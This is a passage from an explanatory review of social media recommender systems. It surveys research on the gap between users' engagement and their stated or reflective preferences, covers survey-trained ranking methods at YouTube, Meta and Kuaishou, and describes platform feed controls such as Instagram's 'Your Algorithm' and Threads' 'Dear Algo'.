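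| Tweet is hostile to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Tweet makes me angry | +0.27 |
| Tweet makes me happy | +0.12 |
| Tweet improves my view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| I want tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| I want tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking favoured angry and partisan tweets, but participants still wanted the tweets it selected slightly more than those in the chronological feed. The gain of 0.06 is small given how much data Twitter had on each person and that the alternative was just the most recent tweets. For political tweets, participants preferred the chronological selection, even though Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

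The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to judge about twenty tweets in a row, including ones they might have scrolled past. Their answers are stated preferences, given quickly and only once, and some might have changed on reflection.

### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on participants' answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want more. The feed contained the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

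However, almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side, while the share attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

The small pool may explain part of this side effect. Twitter had picked about half of the tweets for engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. In another version, the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. That version combines users' answers with the designers' judgement about what is good for public debate.

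Milli and colleagues also mention a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that people may favour their own political side more deliberately than their own race or religion. If so, asking people what they want will not remove political bias from their feeds, because they want some of that bias.

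The simulation used each person's actual answers. A platform would have to predict most answers from a small number of surveys, so its feed would probably match people's wishes less well. No participant used the simulated feed, so the study does not show how people would behave on it or feel about it after a month.

### Why people's behaviour can work against their values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest why a system that learns from users' behaviour might promote posts they do not want. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. A language model labelled the posts with the values they expressed, such as caring or tradition, and the researchers compared these with the values each user said they held.

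Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the ones X was more likely to promote tended to express values that mattered less to the user (−0.15). The mismatch was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. The safest reading is that X tended to promote posts expressing values that Democrats said mattered less to them, with little tendency either way for Republicans.

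The researchers then examined what people did with posts.

| Action | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply in order to argue. In X's older published weights, a predicted reply counted far more than a predicted like. A user who argues with a few posts could therefore see more like them, argue with those too, and then see even more.

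Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test. They recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with labelled values, from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement. People also may not want to read about the values they hold. Someone who cares deeply about nature may use X for football news, so a feed full of football would not mean the system had failed.

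### Recommending what people ideally want to read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) compared two recommenders in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then trained models on the answers to predict each kind of preference.

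In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the posts, and each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. Depending on the group, the system picked the article it predicted the person would most want to read, the one it predicted they would ideally want to read, or one at random. The model of ideal preferences more often chose personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences more often chose a paternity scandal. Participants could accept the recommendation or ask for a random article instead, but everyone read the recommended one, so the researchers could compare reactions without the results depending on who had chosen to read it.

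The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. Apart from the first row, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
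| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People enjoyed the scandal more but benefited more from the finance tips. A company would therefore prefer the recommender based on actual preferences if it asked only about enjoyment, and the other if it asked whether people felt better off. Both recommenders did better than random articles on every measure, so even the one based on actual preferences gave people something they valued.

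"Time well spent" is the closest of these measures to regret, but an average of 3.87 out of 7 does not suggest that many people strongly regretted reading the article. The experiment also involved a single article, and people answered immediately after reading it. Some may have rated financial advice highly because it sounds as if it should make them better off. Participants who received ideal recommendations said they would pay 19 per cent more per month for the service, but nobody charged them. Their stated intention to return is also weaker evidence than a return visit would be.

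### Feeds that young adults built themselves

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a whole feed instead of judging single items. In a preliminary survey, each participant had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as usual. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave far more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not engage more with the high-quality sources.

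This result doesn't show how common the gap is. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had one, so they kept only participants who had engaged with low-quality news but then gave that kind of content at most one coin. They screened out four people who showed no gap.

In the interviews, participants chose one of three invented users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They decided which values should guide that person's feed, then selected and ordered posts from a set of 15. Participants often mentioned accuracy and diversity. The sources at the top of their feeds were more trustworthy than those at the top of a feed sorted by how many reactions the posts had originally received. The participants' feeds also resembled that engagement feed less than randomly generated feeds did.

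The participants' feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed. Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preferences need not lead to echo chambers, whereas Milli and colleagues found that it removed posts from the other political side. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Kim's participants designed feeds for someone else, using posts the researchers had balanced, while Milli's judged tweets for themselves. People may choose more varied news for a stranger than for themselves.

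Participants described the feeds they had made as more satisfying than the engagement feed, but they had just spent part of an hour making them. The engagement feed was also the same for everyone, whereas a real one is personalized. The study is more useful as an account of how people reason about a feed than as a test of whether they would enjoy it. Participants weighed trustworthy news against posts that were entertaining or relevant to the invented user, so even their ideal feeds included more than fact-checks.

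### Limits people set on their own use

Asking people about posts doesn't show whether they would act on their answers. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this with screen time. They define a self-control problem as using more today than one would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and used a phone app to record their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

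A randomly chosen group could also set a daily limit for each app. When someone reached the limit, the app closed, and in most cases the person could not override it until the next day. Although the researchers offered no reward for setting limits, 78 per cent of the group set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day (16 per cent) less than people without the tool. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

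These limits are better evidence of a considered preference than a single survey answer. Participants could have raised or removed them on any day, with the change taking effect the next day, and most left them in place for months. But the preference is about how much time to spend, not what the apps should show. Ruth might set a 30-minute limit and be happy for the app to fill it with clips.

The researchers also measured habit by paying another random group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments ended, these participants still used the apps less than the others, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three. Using an app today therefore makes people use it more later. Allcott and colleagues combined this effect with the results for limits in an economic model and estimated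 that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the 22 minutes measured for the limits, this estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about how habits build up and fade.

Participants varied widely around these averages. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports that about 42 per cent of participants did not want to change the time they spent on their phones, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. According to the model, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

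People can also use something too much and still benefit from it. The brief puts the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, but cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. Participants who received payments reported slightly better well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Neither payments nor limits had a significant effect on happiness or life satisfaction.

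Several features of the experiment could have affected its results. It began early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and the participants were volunteers recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The surveys guided them through setting limits to match their own ideal use, and the researchers expect the tool would have had less effect without this guidance. Short videos have also become much more common since 2020.

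### Turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. According to the University of Texas at Austin's summary, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), participants with the usual ranking spent 73 per cent more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the group with the usual ranking.

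On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43 per cent fewer uncivil posts than the algorithmic feed, but 15 per cent more political content and 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources. Political attitudes did not change significantly.

The political scientist Kevin Munger, writing in the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, takes the drop in time spent as a sign that the chronological feed was an inferior experience. He adds that the ranking had reduced political content, which most people do not want. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that participants instead spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube, which lends his view some support. If the ranked feed had merely been trapping them, they might have used the time for something else, though a habit of watching videos could also explain the move to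 other apps.

Still, shorter use does not show that people were worse off. Allcott's participants gave up money for a tool that shortened their use, and in the two-selves model a longer session can be worth more or less to the user. The Meta experiment also compared the company's ranking with a chronological feed, which ignores preferences about individual posts. Ruth's chronological feed might contain twenty posts by a talkative cousin and place the one documentary she would have watched far down. She could dislike that feed without approving of ranking by engagement.

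Better recommendations can also raise use by helping people find things that suit them. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which an improved recommender increased engagement and moved viewing from a few very popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. This would be expected if the system had become better at matching titles to tastes. However, the evidence is again what people watched, which cannot show whether they were glad afterwards.

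### Turning the algorithm on and off on X

Guess and colleagues could test only what happens when people leave a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people switch to one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people. Both feeds were X's own. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, instead re-ranked X from outside, an approach covered in the section "Letting users choose who ranks their feed".

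Before the experiment, 24 per cent of participants used the chronological feed. When the researchers moved some of them to the algorithmic feed, 82 per cent used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their political opinions also became more conservative; for example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no significant effect on their opinions, and the fall in their engagement was too small to rule out chance. Neither move changed party loyalties.

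The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and people still see posts from accounts they follow after they switch the algorithm off. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A chronological feed therefore partly reflects what an algorithm recommended earlier, so it is an imperfect measure of users' own choices in the Twitter and Facebook studies too. Another possibility is that people who seek out a chronological feed differ from other users, perhaps in how much control they want, and react differently to the same posts.

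The other 76 per cent used the algorithmic feed, but this is weak evidence that they preferred it, because X made it the default. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, yet those who had to give it up used X more. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in well-being in either direction, so the extra use came with no measurable gain or loss in life satisfaction. A better test of these users' preferences would be which feed they select after trying both, once nobody is paying them.

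## Ranking by surveys and later judgements instead of clicks

In Khambatta's experiment, each participant reacted to 42 posts before the system recommended an article. A platform that shows Ruth hundreds of videos a week cannot question her about all of them, but it can estimate what she would say. The usual method has four steps:

1. The app asks a short question, such as "Was this video worth your time?", after a small random sample of views.
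2. Engineers match each answer with what the system knew about the user and the video, including its predictions of a like or a share.
3. A model learns to predict the answers from these data.
4. The system applies the model to every candidate and adds the predicted answer to the ranking score as another weighted term.

In the first section's example, Ruth's midnight clip scored 1.86 and the documentary 1.77. Suppose the survey model gives a 25 per cent chance that she would call the clip worth her time and a 60 per cent chance for the documentary. With a weight of 1, the survey term raises the clip's score to 2.11 and the documentary's to 2.37, so the documentary ranks first. Any weight above about 0.26 would also put it first.

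*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive". Companies that send staff to a workshop on the subject probably use surveys more than most.

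Surveying a random sample of users has an advantage over counting likes, since a small fraction of users often accounts for most engagement. Survey questions can also distinguish between motives that lead to the same click. For example, someone who likes a picture of a singer at the Grammy awards may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

### Surveys at YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou

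YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video and uses a neural network to predict everyone else's answers. Workshop participants said that people almost always choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. One YouTube survey therefore offered mostly superlatives, from "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer a question about whether a post was "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. The company also asked users whether posts were "good for the world", a question it chose, according to former employees, because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If a company tries different wordings until the answers support a change it already wants to make, the survey reflects the company's judgement as well as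 the users'.

On Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, a random sample of viewers rates from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how engineers reduce these ratings to two classes and use them to train a small model, which takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. Meta had previously used simple rules to identify people's interests, and when those rules classed a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2 per cent. It also identified 66.1 per cent of the videos that viewers considered a match, up from 45.4 per cent.

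Meta ranks videos with a high predicted answer modestly higher and moves those with a low one down. It also uses the predictions in candidate generation, which could help Ruth's documentaries reach the ranking stage.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, describe another Meta system, which asks how likely people are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw. A model predicts the probability p of a positive answer and changes the ranking score as follows:

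if p > 0.76: new score = old score + a

if p < 0.38: new score = old score − b × (0.38 − p)

Engineers choose the constants a and b. Scores between the two thresholds stay the same, because the model's predictions for those videos are too uncertain. Engineers set the lower threshold so that about 60 per cent of the predictions below it would be correct, which means the system also demotes many videos people would have welcomed.

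Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking model on the answers and tested it in two parts of a short-video platform. The table compares the live tests of the three systems.

| | Facebook Reels: interest question | Meta: return question | Kuaishou: satisfaction question |
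|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length of test | Over 10 million users | 14 days | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic |
| Favourable survey answers | +5.4% | – | +0.9% and +0.5% |
| Unfavourable survey answers | −6.8% | – | −0.7% and −1.1% |
| Engagement | +5.2% overall | Likes +0.17% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% |
| Retention | Improved (no figure) | Visits per user +0.03% | +0.04% in both parts |

Retention means people keep coming back. The 0.03 per cent gain in visits has a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points, but it is about as large as the gains from changes Meta has launched on Instagram Feed.

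Engagement rose in all three tests, so none shows what a company does when raising satisfaction reduces viewing time. Companies also have little reason to publish tests in which engagement fell. When a model is trained to predict answers to a survey question, a rise in favourable answers to that same question is weak evidence that users are better off.

### Few answers, and who gives them

Because surveys interrupt people, Kuaishou asks its question after only about 0.5 per cent of views, and people respond to fewer than 2 per cent of those questions. The company therefore gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. If a single model learns from both answers and behaviour, the behaviour swamps the answers. Li and colleagues give the survey answers their own set of parameters, which the behavioural data cannot change, and train the system to minimise:

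total error = behaviour error + λ₁ × survey error + λ₂ × alignment error

The survey error compares two videos, i and j, where the answer for i was better:

survey error = −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here s is the predicted satisfaction, and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model scores the better video 2 points higher, the error is about 0.13. If it scores that video 2 points lower, the error is about 2.13. The alignment error then transfers what this model learned to the main model, which ranks the feed. This error is large when the main model does not score the satisfying video far enough above the disappointing one.

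Predictions of individual answers remain poor. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they account for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects or users than for others.

People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose an app surveys 10,000 frequent users and 10,000 occasional users. Of the frequent users, 4 per cent answer, and 80 per cent of those are satisfied. Of the occasional users, 1 per cent answer, and 40 per cent of those are satisfied. The raw result is 360 satisfied answers out of 500, or 72 per cent. Engineers can correct for the difference in response rates by weighting each answer by one divided by the user's chance of responding. Each frequent user's answer then counts 25 times and each occasional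 user's 100 times, and the result falls to 60 per cent.

Bakhshi and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, based on age, region, time on the platform and past behaviour. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, by Google researchers, addresses the same problem in a large commercial recommender that uses predicted satisfaction in its ranking. These weights correct only for differences that the company records. If occasional users mostly answer when they are in a good mood, for example, the 60 per cent is still too high.

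It also matters which videos users are asked about. Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it gets no answers about videos that people skip immediately. Meta's return survey can appear after any recommended video, including a skipped one. *USM* (2024), by TikTok engineers, uses surveys in the feed to find negative experiences, which ranking systems tend to neglect because negative feedback is scarce.

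### What the question measures

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions by testing whether the answers helped predict if a person would come back the next day. The prediction already used 28 days of past behaviour, the person's activity that day and details of the video.

| Survey answer added to the prediction | Number of answers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
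| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Does it match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Will you return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. The interest question did not, although Meta reported that ranking Reels by that question improved retention. These findings can both be true, because a person's answer about one video may be a weak predictor of whether they return the next day, while many slightly better recommendations may still bring more people back.

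The return question predicts retention best, but a user's answer to it is a forecast, not a judgement of value. Ruth opens the app every night, so she could truthfully answer "very likely" after a clip she wishes she had not watched. The 28 days of past behaviour account for some of her habit but cannot show whether she approves of it.

The app's satisfaction and "worth your time" questions ask for a judgement during the video or just afterwards. Li and colleagues chose this timing to capture the immediate experience rather than people's lasting interests or values. Ruth could be satisfied with each of forty clips but unhappy with how she spent her evening.

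Some platforms ask users about a whole visit at the start of the next one. This is closer to Ruth's opinion the next morning, but her answer would not show which videos were at fault. The survey also misses anyone who was unhappy enough not to return. Broader measures rarely change enough to guide decisions. In 2018 Facebook began to favour what it called "meaningful social interaction". The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months.

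### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Another approach uses one action whose meaning seems clear to interpret the rest of the behaviour a platform records. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied this to notifications that Twitter's algorithm sent to millions of users. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimated the probability that a user valued a notification, given everything the user did with it.

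Their trusted action, or anchor, was pressing "See less often". They assumed that people never press it on a notification they value. In that case:

P(valued | behaviour) = 1 − P(press | behaviour) / s

Suppose s, the chance that someone presses the button on a notification they do not value, is 2 per cent. If people press the button on 0.1 per cent of the notifications they reply to, the probability that they valued such a notification is 1 − 0.1/2, or 95 per cent. If they press it on 0.7 per cent of the notifications they click, the probability that they valued one they clicked is 1 − 0.7/2, or 65 per cent.

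Nobody can observe s directly, so the researchers estimated it from data on notifications sent at random and notifications chosen by the algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They also let s depend on whether the person had clicked or opened the notification, since people often look at something before deciding that they want less of it. The table shows how much this last step matters.

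| Behaviour | Probability of value, ignoring the link between looking and pressing | Probability of value, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The starting assumption was a 0.5 probability that the user valued the notification. A click therefore counts as evidence that they valued it only when the link is included, and as evidence against this otherwise. The full model also captures combinations that a simple weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app gives a probability of 0.91 if the person opened the app through the notification, but only 0.64 if they were already in the app when they clicked it.

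Milli, Belli and Hardt wanted to measure something different from engagement, so they did not use it to judge the method. They checked only whether the results made sense, for example whether a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a click. They recommend comparing such estimates with survey answers and asking users why they act as they do. They rejected the "favourite" button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

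People seldom press "see less often" on a video that has absorbed them, even if they later regret watching it, so the method can wrongly count Ruth's midnight viewing as valuable to her. A model like this one would also have treated the twelve-second pause in Brown's example as strong evidence of value. That may be right for most long pauses, but not for one that happened because a spouse was talking.

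### Inferring value from when people return

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (*System-2 Recommenders*, 2024) propose looking at when people come back instead of what they do during a visit. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they distinguish an impulsive self (System 1) from a reflective one (System 2). They assume that a tempting session makes people more likely to return only for a short time afterwards, while a session with real benefit, or utility, has a longer-lasting effect.

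Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The expected rate of visits at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over all past visits, each at its own time t′, and μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway. The number α₁ is how many extra visits a session causes through moreishness, and α₂ is how many it causes through utility. The two β terms determine how quickly each effect fades, with β₁ larger than β₂. Both α terms depend on what the person saw:

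α₁ = φ(v · u₁) and α₂ = φ(v · u₂)

Here v is the average embedding of the items in the session, u₁ represents what the user finds moreish, u₂ represents what benefits the user, and φ converts each dot product into a number between 0 and 0.5. Once the system has estimated u₂ from the timing of past visits, it can rank videos by v · u₂ alone.

Suppose β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 per day. For Ruth, an evening of clips has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and an evening of documentaries has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. The table shows how much each evening adds to her expected rate of visits per day.

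| Time since the session | After clips | After documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each evening leads directly to half an extra visit on average, so a company that only counts those visits would rate the evenings equally. It could tell them apart by looking at when the visits happen.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits can separate the two effects. One condition is that the effects fade at different speeds. Another is that what a person sees does not depend on when they visited before. Real recommenders violate this second condition because they learn from past visits. The experiments show that the calculation works for simulated users who behave as the model assumes, but they did not test whether real people return in this way.

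Habit is the most serious problem. If Ruth opens the app at eleven every night out of habit, the model treats her regular, persistent visits as a sign of utility. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. Allcott's experiment with payments suggests that habits can last for weeks, far longer than the brief effect the model assumes for impulsive use.

Ranking by return visits can also undervalue very useful content. Someone who finds clear instructions for mending a tap has no reason to come back the next day.

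### What pays now and what pays later

Most large social platforms earn money from advertising, so an extra minute of viewing can bring in revenue the same day. Engagement can also bring people back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that platforms rank by engagement for this reason, since people keep using a service substantially more with engagement-ranked feeds than with chronological ones. A group of Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day.

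These comparisons show that ranking by engagement retains more people than hardly ranking at all. They don't show that more weight on engagement always helps, and Cunningham and colleagues give three cases in which a company gained by accepting less of it:

- In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.
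- YouTube later lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.
- Facebook removed some measures of quality, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these people saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

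Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks. A team that judged YouTube's tabloid change after three weeks would have dropped it. Cunningham notes that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. Some platforms keep a comparison group for six to twelve months, which can reveal slower effects, but few changes are tested for that long.

None of the three cases involved surveys. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. The small gains at Meta and Kuaishou are newer evidence in favour, but those tests lasted only one or two weeks.

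Even a company that plans years ahead has a reason to care about users' satisfaction only to the extent that it keeps them coming back. If Ruth decides to open the app only on Sundays, for documentaries, instead of every day, she may get more of what she wants while the company loses six visits a week. A survey could show that she is happier, but managers would still have to decide how many lost visits her greater satisfaction is worth.

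## The controls that platforms offer, and whether they work

Users can use a control whenever they like, such as by pressing "Not interested" on a clip, whereas with survey-trained ranking the platform decides when to ask a question and which one. Controls differ in how much of the recommender system they change.

| What changes | Examples | What Ruth could do |
|---|---|---|
| One item | "Not interested" on TikTok and Facebook | Reject one prank clip |
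| A topic | TikTok's Manage Topics and keyword filters, Meta's Hidden Words | Ask for more history, or hide posts that mention pranks |
| An inferred interest | "Your Algorithm" on Instagram and Facebook | Delete "pranks" from the list of things the app thinks she likes |
| The whole history | Instagram's reset | Start again without months of midnight viewing |
| The ordering rule | Chronological feed | See the newest posts from accounts she follows |

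Tapping the X on a Facebook post hides it and trains the system to deliver fewer posts like it, according to Meta's *User Control*, a list updated in March 2026. But the tap doesn't record why the user hid the post. Someone who hides a 40-second clip about a medieval siege because it is too short may then see less about the Middle Ages.

Word filters are more predictable. Meta's example is a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with "meat" or "steak" in the caption or hashtags, though an uncaptioned photo of a steak would still appear. TikTok's topic controls are broader. "Creative arts", an example in AIChief's *Social media's new era*, covers painting, drawing, graphic design and art tutorials. Trattner (2026) notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that, as TikTok itself says, these controls do not remove a subject entirely.

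A reset is the least selective of these tools. Instagram starts personalising again from whatever the user does next, so Ruth would lose her recommendations for history videos along with the pranks. If she kept watching clips at midnight, her old feed would probably return.

### Putting inferred interests into words

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people which interests the system has inferred. Instagram began testing it on Reels in October 2025 and launched it there for all US users in December. It reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. According to Social Media Today, users tap an icon at the top of the Reels feed to see a list of topics. They can add or remove topics, and tap one to see examples of the videos it covers.

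Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the technical change behind this in a June 2026 essay, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. Ranking systems have long represented posts as embeddings. A photo of one of the actor Colman Domingo's outfits, for example, lies close to a video about menswear by his stylist. Until recently, these positions were only numbers. Large language models can now describe a cluster of nearby posts in words, such as "men's fashion". The platform can show users the labels for the clusters that interest them most, and users can say which ones are wrong.

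The claim is plausible, and Kuaishou's shopping system labels people's actions in a similar way. However, a label describes what the posts have in common, not why someone watched them. "Pranks" may accurately name the videos Ruth watches but poorly describe what she wants. The ranking models can also keep using the original numbers, which contain patterns that no label covers. If she deletes "pranks", the system may still have learned to show her short, loud videos late at night.

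Mosseri also writes that following an account used to be a meaningful way to shape a feed, until recommendations took over. Your Algorithm does not reverse this. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, pointed out at the June launch that users could not ask it for more posts from accounts they follow. When Mosseri previewed new versions later that month, users asked for this option in the most popular comments, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). Instagram says it is working on letting users request particular people, moods and types of content.

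### Requests in the user's own words

Meta introduced "Dear Algo" on Threads, its text-based app, in February 2026. A user writes a public post that starts with those words and asks for more or less of something, and the feed changes for three days. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests asking for more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a TV show the user hasn't caught up on. Users can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed.

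Meta turns down some requests. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, gives two main reasons: the app does not allow or recommend the content, or does not have enough of it yet. Posts that appear because of a request carry a note saying so.

Asking publicly to see less about gambling or an illness is awkward. Ammon News reports in *Social media's next evolution* that the later "Your Algo" feature keeps requests private and lets users choose whether they last one, three or seven days.

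Facebook added free-text requests in October 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the app may also ask a follow-up question after someone presses "Not interested". Ruth could then answer that the siege clip was too short. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but it combines these instructions with its existing signals. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) adds that a newly added interest gets extra weight only for a limited time. The section "Steering a feed with written instructions" explains how a system can turn such requests into scores.

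### Testing the buttons

A platform can record a user's feedback without changing its recommendations much. The Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's feedback buttons in 2022 by giving volunteers a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every suggested video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, chosen by random assignment. Mozilla concluded that none of YouTube's buttons reliably stopped similar videos from being recommended. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes this design as more realistic than a test with automated accounts can be, but uses automated accounts itself because they allow more control.

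*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's mobile app with automated accounts that simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. Videos on the topic made up 38 to 45 per cent of these feeds, compared with 1.5 to 8.5 per cent for accounts that skipped everything.

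The researchers then copied these accounts by sending the same viewing records to TikTok from new accounts, so they could treat several accounts with identical viewing histories differently. They first tried this with cooking, over another 200 videos per account.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
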